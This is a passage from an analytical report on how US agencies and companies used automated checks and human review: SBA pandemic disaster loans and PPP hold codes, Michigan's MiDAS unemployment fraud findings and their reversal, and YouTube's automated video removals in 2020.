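The August instructions also made it harder for some honest applicants to get loans. Officers now had to decline any application with certain warnings, including a phone number or email address in someone else's name. An applicant who used an accountant's email address, as many of the borrowers Carranza defended had done, could be refused and have to request reconsideration with more documents. SBA had widened human review of approvals while removing officers' discretion over some refusals. It is unclear how many eligible businesses lost out, but the automated checks had wrongly rejected eligible businesses before. When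 SBA invited applicants who had failed checks for the grants to correct their details, more than 338,000 businesses passed and received over $1 billion.

### Whether the added review caught bad loans

The best test of the restored human review is the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inspection of SBA's Internal Controls* (2022), which examined 40 payments from the first half of 2021. All went to businesses whose tax numbers suggested that they had registered after the January 2020 cutoff. Batch approval had ended by then, so SBA employees should have reviewed these loans.

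| Payments examined | Number | Should not have been approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before SBA checked tax records | 30 | 16 (about $1.1 million) |
| After SBA checked tax records | 10 | 4 ($838,000) |

The staff concluded that the later controls were more effective, but the sample is too small for much of a comparison. One more bad loan among the ten would have made the two rates almost equal. The failure rate of 20 in 40 also doesn't apply to the whole program, because the inspectors deliberately chose suspicious cases. It does show that people mishandled cases that deserved attention.

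In four of the files, the loan officer had saved a screenshot showing that the business was founded after the cutoff, and SBA paid anyway. In another, the officer declined the loan because of a fraud alert and other warnings. The team leader reversed the decision and told the officer to obtain a Social Security card, a bank statement and proof of the tax number. The officer approved the loan without ever getting the card. The man named on the application later told SBA that he had not applied and did not own a business. These reviewers had the information they needed and, unlike Australia's aged care assessors, the power to act on it. Haste may explain some of the errors, but none of the ten recommendations in Ware's 2020 report was to lower SBA's hourly targets.

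Adding tax records helped less than it could have because the IRS was backlogged and often could not supply them. From May 2021, officers had to ask applicants for a copy of their return instead, and sometimes paid before receiving one.

GAO describes a loan of $346,600 that SBA paid in December 2021, when every new check was in place. The borrower claimed to run a nonprofit and had invented its accounts. The system flagged the application for several reasons, including missing tax records, and staff cleared the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more documents. The borrower spent most of the money on personal items, including a vacation and two vehicles, and got 21 months in prison. GAO chose this case because the fraud had succeeded, so it doesn't show how often that happened. The weakness in the review was that staff asked the applicant to resolve doubts about the application,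 whereas Australian compliance officers before Robodebt could get payroll records from the employer.

Reviewers also depended on what the software showed them. In a sample of 278 loans and grants to borrowers on the Do Not Pay lists, the inspector general found that SBA's system had no warnings about the matches, partly because the agency had not checked all the lists. SBA's financial auditor found that the agency could not show a consistent process for resolving hold codes, which mark loans that need checking.

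The Select Subcommittee treated criminal prosecutions as evidence that the new review worked, because nearly 95% of them involved applications from late March to August 2020. This is weak evidence, since about 81% of the loans dated from before August and prosecutors had had less time to bring cases over later ones. Total loans to applicants with shared internet addresses also kept growing after the reversal, from $62.7 billion at the end of July to $73 billion at the end of September, although some of these applicants may have been legitimate clients of the same accountant. The new review probably stopped some fraud, but nobody has measured how much.

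### After the program closed

SBA stopped taking new applications at the end of 2021 and the program ended in May 2022, so nobody can know whether staff would have kept reviewing every loan. They apparently did so for about 21 months, when demand was far lower than in the spring of 2020. Managers could easily have reversed the change with another email, since it rested on emails to staff. SBA still makes ordinary disaster loans, and a disaster large enough to overwhelm that program would test whether human review lasts under heavy demand.

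SBA could not use tax records to recheck the loans it had already made, because borrowers had not given permission for this when they applied. It referred almost 3 million blocked applications, loans and grants to the inspector general as likely fraud. His office told GAO that about 2 million of the referrals were unusable, for reasons such as duplication or too little information. SBA has also been slow to recover money from cases that the inspectors identified. AI Analytics' *SBA* (2022) still lists as open the recommendation to review the 20 bad loans in the follow-up sample and recover about $2 million, but it is an automated copy of federal oversight records and may be out of date.

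## The Paycheck Protection Program: how two million flagged loans were cleared

SBA's other large pandemic program, the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), lent about $800 billion through banks and other private lenders. The agency checked very little before the money went out in 2020. That August it began screening loans it had already guaranteed, and its software flagged about 2 million of them for closer review. Four months later SBA started removing the flags in bulk, and it resolved about 1.7 million of the loans without manual review. Honest borrowers were waiting for an answer and SBA had a legal deadline to meet, but it also cleared some loans that should have had manual review under its own rules.

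### Certifications and the full guarantee

The program opened in April 2020 to help small businesses keep paying their staff. A business applied to a lender, and if it spent the money on payroll, rent and similar costs, the Small Business Administration (SBA) would forgive the loan and repay the lender. SBA also guaranteed the whole loan, so the lender would be repaid even if the borrower defaulted.

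Lenders had to collect the borrower's signed certifications, look at payroll documents, confirm the average monthly payroll and follow anti-money-laundering rules. They did not have to check whether the borrower's statements were true, and Congress protected lenders that relied on them. In terms of the break-even rule, the lender's counted loss was close to zero, so extra checks would only have delayed its fee. Lenders earned about $46 billion in fees, roughly $4,000 a loan. Congress gave SBA $1.5 billion to run this and its other pandemic programs. SBA published both totals in a June 2023 report on fraud, which recommended that lenders in future programs have something to lose.

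When a lender asked SBA to guarantee a loan, SBA checked only for duplicate applications, and that check sometimes failed. Lenders paid out more than one loan to 4,260 borrowers with matching tax numbers or matching names and addresses.

The main reason was speed. The country had lost 21 million private sector jobs by May 2020, and lenders approved about 5.2 million loans worth $525 billion in four months. SBA deliberately put more of its checks at the forgiveness stage than at the application stage, according to its inspector general's report *SBA's Paycheck Protection Program Loan Review Processes* (2022). This was defensible, because a business that could not pay its staff in April might have closed by June, but it worked only if somebody carried out the later checks.

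### Flagging past loans and screening new ones

In June 2020 GAO warned that SBA had no plan for dealing with fraud in the program. From August a contractor's software compared the existing loans with public records and other databases. It put a hold code on any loan with a possible problem, and somebody was supposed to resolve the code before SBA forgave the loan or the borrower got a second one. About 1.96 million loans, or 38% of the total, received at least one code.

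SBA's plan had two levels of human review. Contractors would examine the flagged loans, research the borrowers and ask for documents. SBA staff would then review the loans the contractors could not clear, every loan of $2 million or more, and a random sample of the rest.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, sued for the records of these codes. POGO's *The Great Pandemic Swindle* counts 4.3 million codes on nearly 2.3 million loans up to September 2021, a larger number because SBA kept screening loans. The most common code, on 785,089 loans, meant that the business apparently did not exist by 15 February 2020, the legal cutoff. Another 239,144 loans went to businesses that seemed inactive, and 4,663 matched a death record.

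Many of the flagged loans were probably fine. About 554,000 were flagged for a possible criminal record. The program's original rule could disqualify owners who faced charges but had not been convicted. A federal court struck that rule down, and the government narrowed it twice. Strictly applying the original rule would have punished many people whom the program later accepted.

In January 2021 SBA began screening applications before lenders paid out the loans. The software applied 19 rules, and an application with a hold code could not proceed until the lender resolved the code. SBA credits the new process with stopping 174,000 applications worth $3.7 billion that lenders had approved. Some of those applicants may have been honest but ineligible, and others may have been wrongly stopped, but the figure is still the best evidence that the added checks did some good. About two-thirds of the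 program's eventual lending had gone out before the screening began.

At first, SBA also could not screen applicants against the Treasury's restricted lists of people with unpaid federal debts or bans on federal awards, because it had not completed the necessary paperwork. For two months it relied on public lists and found 2,777 doubtful applications. The inspector general later ran the same applications through the restricted lists and found another 59,893, worth about $1.9 billion.

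Lender employees usually resolved the codes on new applications. Under SBA instructions from March 2021, lenders could clear certain codes by getting a written certification and supporting documents from the borrower. This was more than lenders had needed in 2020, but the proof still came from the borrower. GAO describes a loan of about $73,000 that was approved in March 2021 on invented payroll records. The software flagged the business's formation date, and the lender certified that it had the right documents. Neither the lender nor the software detected the borrower's criminal record.

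### Clearing the codes in bulk

SBA began narrowing the review of past loans before it introduced the new screening. A memo of 19 November 2020 let it clear loans in batches if their only hold codes were ones it considered low risk. A second memo, on 30 December, let it approve loans of $150,000 or less without manual review, depending on an analysis of many loans together.

Machine learning played a smaller part. The contractor trained a model on 20,000 loans that people had already reviewed, using 37 pieces of information about each, and applied it to 129,000 others. Based on the model's results, the contractor recommended that SBA forgive about 92,000 loans without manual review, about 5% of the 1.7 million that SBA cleared this way. Simpler rules based on loan size and codes must have accounted for most of the rest.

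Only 275 of the 20,000 loans in the training set, or 1.4%, had needed further analysis. A model that cleared every loan would have agreed with the reviewers 98.6% of the time, so high overall accuracy would be little evidence that the model could spot bad loans. Like the Dutch risk model, it also learned to miss what its reviewers missed, which might have included forged payroll records. Unlike the Dutch model, which selected people for checks, this one was used to exempt them.

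According to POGO's data, SBA closed 953,302 codes on 8 December 2020 and almost 1.8 million on 6 January 2021, together about 64% of all the codes in the data. These figures count codes, and many loans had more than one. Each mass closing came within three weeks of one of the memos. The second came five days before SBA began accepting applications for a second round of loans, which businesses with open codes could not get. An SBA spokesperson told POGO that the agency could not comment on the Trump administration's decisions.

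On 16 January SBA also closed 99.1% of the codes that marked loans above $2 million for special review. POGO infers that not all of these loans got the full review that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had promised. That may be right, but closing a code did not necessarily end a loan's review, because SBA staff began examining the largest loans by hand four days later.

By 12 May 2021, SBA had forgiven about 3.1 million loans. It had reviewed 28,727 of them by hand, less than 1%. KPMG's audit of SBA's accounts that year, published by SBA OIG (2021), found that the agency had not checked its contractor's work on the loans the contractor cleared, and had paid lenders $49 billion for loans with unresolved questions about eligibility. SBA disputed how serious the weakness was.

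Lenders wanted SBA to deal with the codes on new applications too. *SBA Outlines Process for PPP Lenders to Clear Hold Codes, Error Messages* (2021), in the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal, reports that SBA announced a scoring model in March to release first-time applications that posed minimal risk. The association had lobbied for a solution before the program's money ran out. But GAO concluded that SBA did not apply machine learning to new applications in 2021. SBA may never have used the model as announced, or its officials may later have described it differently.

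### The deadline and the largest loans

The law gave SBA 90 days after a lender's forgiveness decision to pay the lender. By May 2021, SBA had missed that deadline for 107,168 loans worth $66.4 billion. Of the 813 payments it had completed on loans of $2 million or more, 799 were late. Another 10,653 of these large loans had waited more than 90 days for a decision. Managers acknowledged that the delays left borrowers unsure whether they would have to repay, which could affect a company's decisions about hiring or borrowing.

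SBA caused part of the delay. It did not settle its general review plan until October 2020 or its checklist for the largest loans until January 2021, and the contractor's funding also came late.

In June 2021, under the Biden administration, SBA stopped reviewing every loan of $2 million or more and began reviewing only those with unresolved hold codes and a random sample of the others. It also stopped asking whether large borrowers had needed the money, because its completed reviews had found that most had applied in good faith. SBA argued that the new approach would target fraud better, use staff better and spare borrowers uncertainty.

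The same change let SBA review riskier loans first, even if the borrower had not applied for forgiveness. This was an improvement, since a fraudster has little reason to apply and draw attention to the loan. But SBA would now forgive some loans before reviewing them. Managers argued that this did not increase the agency's financial exposure, because the guarantee obliged SBA to pay the lender in any case. The inspector general replied that recovering money from a borrower would be harder after forgiveness.

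As a rough estimate, if each review took an hour and cost $60, reviewing the 1.7 million loans would have cost about $102 million, or 0.2% of what lenders earned in fees, but would have taken 1,000 people more than ten months. As with the disaster loans, time was probably a bigger obstacle than money. If 1.4% of the loans had problems, as in the training set, and the average loan was $20,000, each review would have uncovered an average of $275 of doubtful lending, and SBA would have had to recover more than a fifth of that to cover the cost. The problem rate among the loans SBA cleared was probably lower. A check before payment could have saved the full amount, so postponing review to the forgiveness stage made it less valuable.

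### The 2024 sample

The strongest evidence that SBA cleared codes wrongly comes from a small group of loans that the inspector general had specifically warned it about. SBA OIG's *SBA's Eligibility and Forgiveness Review of PPP Loans Made to Borrowers* (2024) followed up an earlier finding that 57,473 loans from 2020 matched the Treasury's Do Not Pay lists. More than half dropped out of this group after the government decided that unpaid federal student loans no longer disqualified a borrower, and SBA cancelled several hundred others. That left 25,634 loans worth about $2.7 billion. SBA's own plan required a person to review any loan the inspector general referred.

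The investigators sampled 176 of these loans and found that SBA had properly resolved 84. It had cleared another 49 by citing internal memos that did not deal with Do Not Pay matches. These were the two from late 2020 and a third, from June 2021, that only explained the new order of reviews. The files on the other 43 did not contain enough evidence to support the decision.

| Reason for the match | Cleared by memo | Cleared without enough evidence |
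|---|---|---|
| Unpaid or defaulted federal debt | 33 | 38 |
| Banned from federal awards | 8 | 4 |
| Listed as dead | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 43 |

The inspector general projected that SBA had forgiven 12,234 of the 25,634 loans, or 48%, without verifying that the borrower was eligible. These loans were worth over $1.4 billion. The 48% is lower than the 52% in the sample because the investigators sampled the three kinds of match separately. Some of these borrowers may have been eligible. For example, someone wrongly listed as dead could have corrected the error with an identity document if anyone had asked for one.

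SBA replied that it had since reviewed 81 of the 92 loans and had been right to clear them, and that it needed more documents for the other 11. It argued that some of the debts did not count because they were not federal loans. The inspector general cited a statute that bars people with most kinds of overdue federal debt from getting federal loans, and SBA had no waiver except for student debt. SBA's legal argument is arguable, but it does not explain why SBA cleared loans despite a match to death records.

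SBA also estimated that clearing these codes by memo had affected 0.0001% of its PPP loans. That is about a dozen out of 11.5 million, so SBA seems to have counted only the errors it had admitted in the sample and divided them by all the loans in the program. The relevant comparison is with the 25,634 loans the sample represented.

SBA could have acted on another group of loans before the money went out. The inspector general had told it about matched loans that lenders had not yet paid out, and 1,799 of these remained after the student loan change and some cancellations. But SBA was reviewing only loans whose borrowers had applied for forgiveness, which they could not do until they had spent the money. Lenders paid out the full $89 million in these loans.

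### Two estimates of fraud

The inspector general and SBA published conflicting estimates of fraud in the pandemic programs in June 2023. MeriTalk gives the inspector general's breakdown by program.

| | Inspector general | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Potential fraud | Likely fraud |
| Paycheck Protection Program | $64 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Disaster loans and grants | Over $136 billion | About $28 billion |
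| Total | Over $200 billion | About $36 billion, including two smaller programs |
| Share of money paid out | At least 17% | 3% |

Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Potential fraud includes any loan with suspicious features that need further review, and SBA itself found more than $400 billion of applications and payments in that category. Likely fraud covers loans that SBA still considered suspicious after a person had reviewed them, plus a projection for unfinished reviews. Neither figure measures proven fraud, which only a court can establish.

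The inspector general's figure almost certainly includes honest borrowers, such as some of the clients who shared an accountant's internet address in the disaster program. SBA's figure can miss fraud, because loans cleared in bulk never reached a reviewer who could label them likely fraud. This matters most for PPP, where the inspector general's estimate is almost nine times SBA's, compared with about five times for disaster lending. The true amount of fraud could easily lie between the two estimates.

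SBA could also use repayments to check its fraud estimate for disaster loans, which borrowers have to repay. It expected about 86% of borrowers to make at least one payment and about 8% to fail for ordinary business reasons. The remaining 6%, or about $24 billion, might be fraud. This method may miss some cases, because a fraudster could make one payment to avoid attention. It would not work for PPP, because a fraudster could get the loan forgiven instead of repaying it. GAO found that SBA had forgiven two loans, totalling about $41,000, for a man who was in a state prison when he claimed to be running a business.

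The number of PPP loans that SBA referred to the inspector general as likely fraud is also in doubt. SBA said in 2023 that it had referred 188,000. In August 2024 its officials told GAO that they had sent about 54,000 with complete files, and that another 77,000 had gone to other staff within the agency for further review. Together these total about 131,000, well short of 188,000.

Computer analysis found some fraud that individual reviewers would probably have missed. By comparing borrowers, loans and lenders, SBA identified 2,800 possible fraud networks involving almost $2 billion. That supports using software to decide where people should look, but it does not justify clearing a loan without human review when the borrower matched a death record.

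### Lending controls from 2022 to 2026

SBA OIG's *SBA's Handling of Potentially Fraudulent Paycheck Protection Program Loans* found that SBA had no clear division of responsibility for suspicious loans and no central body in charge of fraud. SBA created a fraud risk board of senior officials in February 2022. It also increased its anti-fraud review teams from 2 to 280 full-time employees, mainly to handle identity theft in the pandemic programs.

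Two smaller programs that SBA launched in 2021, for restaurants and entertainment venues, had these checks from the start. The restaurant program flagged about 9,000 applications, and by SBA's own estimate, only 0.75% of the money it paid out was likely fraud. This suggests that reviewing flagged cases before payment is manageable when there are few enough of them, though it does not show what the same staff could have done with 2 million flagged loans.

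SBA still uses hold codes beyond the pandemic programs. When it could not settle the 11 disputed loans in the 2024 sample, it placed codes on them to block the borrowers from any other SBA financing until it resolved the disputes. Such a code can protect later lending even when the original money has been lost, but only if staff record why they remove it. In 2024 the agency partly agreed that clear guidance on keeping such evidence was essential, but gave no plan to revise its own guidance.

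SBA also refused to promise manual review in future programs. The inspector general had recommended controls to ensure that a person reviewed every loan with a Do Not Pay match, including in future stimulus programs. Managers disagreed, saying they would continue to use data analysis to find categories of loans that could go without manual review, especially in emergencies. They have a point about emergencies, but a Do Not Pay match is a specific warning, and about 1% of the 2020 loans in the original search had one. SBA could have had a person review each of those loans.

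SBA has since stopped using the machine-learning tool. In June 2023 it called the tool the "first of its kind artificial intelligence", but officials later told GAO they did not consider it AI, and SBA never listed it in the inventory of AI systems that federal agencies then had to keep.

SBA's ordinary loan guarantees have followed a similar cycle. The agency loosened its underwriting rules for lenders in 2023 and tightened them in 2025. These rules govern how carefully lenders must assess borrowers, so tightening them does not necessarily mean that SBA employees see more applications. Unlike PPP lenders, lenders in the ordinary program normally bear part of the loss on a bad loan, which gives them a reason to check borrowers carefully.

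Some review of old loans has continued. After the 2024 findings, SBA agreed to examine the 1,799 loans that lenders had paid out despite the warning, the 59,893 that its first screening had missed in 2021, and 47,940 more from 2020 that the Treasury had mistakenly left out of its original search. It planned to finish by the end of January 2025. That March, the inspector general again cited the $200 billion estimate, according to *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud* (Coleman, 2025). Congress has extended the time limit for prosecuting fraud in both loan programs from five years to ten, so prosecutors can bring cases over the 2020 loans until 2030.

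## Michigan's unemployment agency: automated fraud findings, human review and the pandemic

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. When the state rechecked the accusations, it withdrew about 70% of them. Before the pandemic, the agency handed fraud findings back to its staff, and the legislature made this a legal requirement, which covered accusations but not payments. During the pandemic, the agency paid as much as $8.5 billion to fraudsters.

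### How MiDAS found fraud

In 2011 the agency and its contractors began developing the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its benefits system. The agency wanted the software to automate as many decisions as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS began issuing fraud findings without staff involvement in October 2013, InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports.

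Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a claimant's benefit depended on weekly earnings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If the resulting figures conflicted with the claimant's report, the system sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did not replying. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the same court described how the system then collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. State law set the penalty at 400%, and officials told the Associated Press (2017) that they could not lower it on their own.

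In an invented example, a man earns $3,900 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims $362 a week for the remaining nine weeks. MiDAS spreads his earnings over all 13 weeks, as if he had earned $300 in each. At the time, each dollar of earnings reduced the benefit by 40 cents, so the system calculates an overpayment of $120 a week, or $1,080 in total. A 400% penalty adds $4,320. He owes nothing, but if he misses the questionnaire, he is billed $5,400. Robodebt later made the same mistake with annual income, though its fee was 10%.

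Claimants could easily miss the questionnaire. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recorded the claimants' allegation that the agency sent it only to their online accounts, without a letter or an email. Teddy Broe had stopped checking his account because he was no longer claiming benefits. The agency billed him more than $8,000, took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late.

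Grant Bauserman did protest a demand for $19,910 in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, three weeks after he sued, it reviewed what he had submitted, accepted that he had been eligible, and declared the findings void. Both men got their money back.

The agency had little financial reason to look for such mistakes. According to a guest commentary in Bridge Michigan, *Isn't unemployment enough of a burden without a kick from a robo-enforcer?*, the state fund holding the penalties grew from $3 million to nearly $70 million in three years. The break-even rule assumes that an organization counts some loss from a wrongful action, however small, but here a false finding that nobody contested brought in money. The commentary supported a bill to restrict the system, and the fund's growth doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

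### What the state found when it rechecked

The agency first reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 of them, overturned 93%, and was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). In response, Michigan congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every automated fraud finding, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

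The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, then in charge of unemployment benefits, published the full results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover unappealed fraud penalties from October 2013 to August 2015. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
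|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so only the fraud penalty was wrong. In others, the person had not earned the employer's reported wages during the weeks of the claim. The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million in all.

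Review by investigators appears to have halved the error rate, but the table includes only people the agency ended up accusing. It leaves out the cases in which review did the most good, where an investigator examined a flag and dropped it.

The share of errors that reviewers correct, q, could be roughly anywhere from zero to 86%, depending on how reliable the investigators' flags were. Suppose the flags were as unreliable as the computer's own findings, so that 850 in every 1,000 were wrong. If investigators dropped no genuine fraud, they must have cleared about 732 of the 850 for only 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, which would put q at 86%. But investigators may have received stronger cases. If only 44% of their flags were wrong, they could have approved every flag and produced the same result, with q at zero. The number of flags they dropped would narrow this range considerably,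 but the agency did not include it in its announcement.

The division between the two groups is also unclear. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report from May, lists roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, while the agency's August count has 22,589 cases referred to an investigator. The computer-only row therefore probably includes some cases that an employee had worked on. If that row includes all of the first 22,427 cases, the agency reversed only about 75% of the rest of the row, which would be consistent with some of those cases having had a little human attention.

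Even so, 44% is a very poor result for findings that had gone to a person. The interim report helps explain it. Of the cases involving staff that the agency had reversed by May, 72% had involved averaged quarterly wages, so staff, like Robodebt's officers, had often relied on the same faulty estimate as the computer. The agency was also judging its own earlier work, so an outside reviewer might have reversed more.

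### Putting people back in charge of fraud findings

The agency said it ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and let only trained staff make them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) instead describes the promise as having employees double-check what MiDAS had found, which is a weaker arrangement because the employee starts from the computer's conclusion. The state's auditors also said in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them.

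The legislature then turned the practice into law. The House passed the bill 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, and Governor Rick Snyder signed it on 31 December 2016. According to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), the law prohibits penalizing a claimant or an employer over a "computer identified discrepancy" unless an employee has examined evidence of an intentional violation. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also forbids the agency to prorate quarterly wages when reducing benefits for part-time earnings.

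The ban on prorating may protect people more than the requirement for a human examiner, because staff had relied on averages too. The reversal of Robodebt a few weeks later did not include such a ban.

At about the same time, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the practices it had adopted after August 2015. The head of the Talent Investment Agency, Wanda Stokes, had apologised and moved the unemployment agency's director to another job. In December 2017 the state enacted further changes from a package of eight bills. One of the bills, *Enrolled House Bill No. 5166* (2017), changed the fraud penalties from July 2018. MichiganVotes' *2017 House Bill 5165 / Public Act 225* (2017) describes another, which set deadlines for the state to act and let employers and individuals swear that an impostor had filed a claim.

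The Michigan Supreme Court (2021) further limited the agency by invalidating fraud "redeterminations" it had issued without an original finding of fraud.

Bauserman's class action took seven years. The state argued first that he had sued too late and then that people could not claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the day the state took his property, so he had sued in time. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Justice Viviano, dissenting, thought only the legislature could create such a claim.

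About 40,000 workers could now sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That October the state settled for $20 million (Chartrand, 2022), or about $500 per worker before legal costs. With the earlier refunds, the total was about $41 million, less than the price of MiDAS. The ruling probably matters more than the money, because the agency now has to include possible damages when it weighs the cost of a false accusation.

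### Paying claims in the pandemic

The agency paid out about $39.9 billion from mid-March 2020 to the end of June 2022, according to WXYZ's *'Not effective': Audit criticizes Michigan Unemployment Agency operations during pandemic*. Speed took priority, as it had with the federal pandemic loans. In its reply to the auditors, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency said that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in need.

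For part of this period the agency ran without Fraud Manager, a tool that flags unusual claims for further review before payment. The agency paid as much as an estimated $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, about a fifth of everything it paid, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Separately, auditors identified more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, some from people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

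Honest claimants also had trouble getting benefits. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false fraud findings as an advocate for claimants, ran the agency from June 2019. He told Bridge Michigan that MiDAS had a low rate of successful claims "baked into the system". The share of jobless people who qualified had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. The state had also tightened its eligibility rules in 2011, so the software can't have caused the whole fall. But in one year, 78% of Michigan's improper denials came from claimants' inadvertent errors, the highest rate in the country. An employee could have cleared up many of them with a phone call.

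Governor Gretchen Whitmer ordered the agency to use Fraud Manager or a similar tool consistently, so that unusual claims would get further review before payment. This meant more claims were held for review, which hurt the people waiting for payment. If the tool holds 10,000 claims and 100 reviewers each clear ten a day, the last honest claimant waits two working weeks with no income. California had the same problem when it froze payments. Checking claims after payment creates a different hardship, because people have already spent the money. In July 2021 Bridge Michigan reported that 648,000 people might have to repay benefits after the state changed its rules.

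### What the auditors found

The last of the state's five pandemic audits came out in December 2023 and dealt largely with the Investigations Division, which the agency had set up as part of its 2017 reforms. McClallen (2023) reports that the division had not tried to identify 70% of the people who claimed in someone else's name, had not tried to recover 96.7% of the related payments, and had not referred 90% of the fraudulent claims to law enforcement.

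Software errors still affected the penalties, this time in favor of people who had committed fraud. McClallen takes the auditors to mean that the agency undercounted penalties by at least 49.4%, while Michigan Capitol Confidential, an advocacy outlet, interprets the same figure as how often the agency set them too low. Either way, the agency may have missed $840 million. In a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, it had set the wrong penalty or none in 84%. The auditors traced errors to the programming of MiDAS, on which the agency still relied heavily. An employee may well have made the fraud finding in each of these cases, but apparently nobody checked the penalty amount.

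The agency responded that it had already dealt with most of the issues in the audit. *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) cites a new fraud bureau led by an attorney, charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. The amount recovered is about 1% of the highest estimate of the fraud.

### The replacement system

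Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS with a new system, MiUI, which was late. The agency moved employers to it in February 2026 and claimants on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that state officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims. In *General MiUI Questions*, the agency promises faster processing, "streamlined manual processes" and links to other databases to identify fraudulent claims.

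This probably means people will read a smaller share of claims. That need not hurt anyone if the staff really do move to the hard cases, and under the 2016 act a database match can start an inquiry but cannot by itself justify a penalty. It is concerning, though, that people can no longer file a claim by phone or use the old automated phone line to certify for benefits, so more of them depend on an online account like the one Broe had stopped checking.

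The agency also shut down claims for a week before the launch. Its director, Jason Palmer, told claimants that they might get a notice saying they had filed late, and that his team would work through these, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. A mistaken late notice is much less serious than a fraud finding, but staff again have to correct the software's errors after the notices go out. Claimants have somewhat better protection if something goes wrong, since a law in force since July 2026 revised the appeals process and gave people more chances to ask for a hardship waiver, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect*.

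The safeguards on fraud findings appear to have survived the pandemic, although the evidence is indirect. The auditors' main complaints in 2023 were that the agency accused too few people and charged them too little, the reverse of what MiDAS did in 2014. But auditors looking for missed fraud may not notice false accusations. The state could settle the question by repeating its 2017 review on a sample of recent findings.

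If the safeguards stayed in place, they probably added to the backlog. When an employee has to examine the evidence in each case, the agency cannot accuse people as fast as it could with MiDAS, which may be why it never pursued some of the impostors.

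## Companies that brought people back: YouTube, Klarna and Amazon

YouTube, Klarna and Amazon all ran into trouble after giving software more of their work, and they responded faster than most of the public agencies. YouTube began bringing moderators back about six months after it sent them home in 2020. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course on customer service 17 months after a hiring freeze. Amazon reportedly tightened its rules on software changes within days of an outage in March 2026. By comparison, Michigan took 22 months to stop its automatic fraud findings, and Australia took more than four years to stop averaging incomes. But the SBA, also a public agency, ended batch approval of disaster loans after about four months.

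Competition probably explains some of the speed, but mainly where the company itself bears the loss. Amazon loses sales at once when shoppers can't check out, but if YouTube deletes someone's harmless video, that person may have no other site with a comparable audience. Competition also rewards companies for cutting staff. The evidence is thinner than for the agencies because most of it comes from the companies' own figures and leaked documents rather than from an ombudsman or auditor who read the files.

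### YouTube's choice in March 2020

YouTube removes videos that break its rules on child safety, violence, hate speech and other matters. Normally its software flags a suspicious video and a human reviewer decides whether to remove it. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. If that means at least 2 million, and YouTube was removing about 6 million, then roughly 25% or more of the flagged videos broke no rule. The reviewers were making real decisions and correcting many errors.

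When the pandemic took part of YouTube's 10,000-person moderation team offline, the company let its software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check would have been accurate but left more harmful videos up. YouTube accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

To limit the harm to people who post videos, YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals and stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Three strikes within 90 days can close a channel permanently, so people whose videos were wrongly removed now usually kept their channels. Michigan's agency, by contrast, added a 400% penalty to findings that nobody had checked.

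### Removals and appeals

YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos between April and June 2020, the most it had ever removed in a quarter. That was about 87% more than the 6.1 million removed in the previous quarter, although the company described it as more than double. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the same months of 2019, so the year-on-year increase was 27%.

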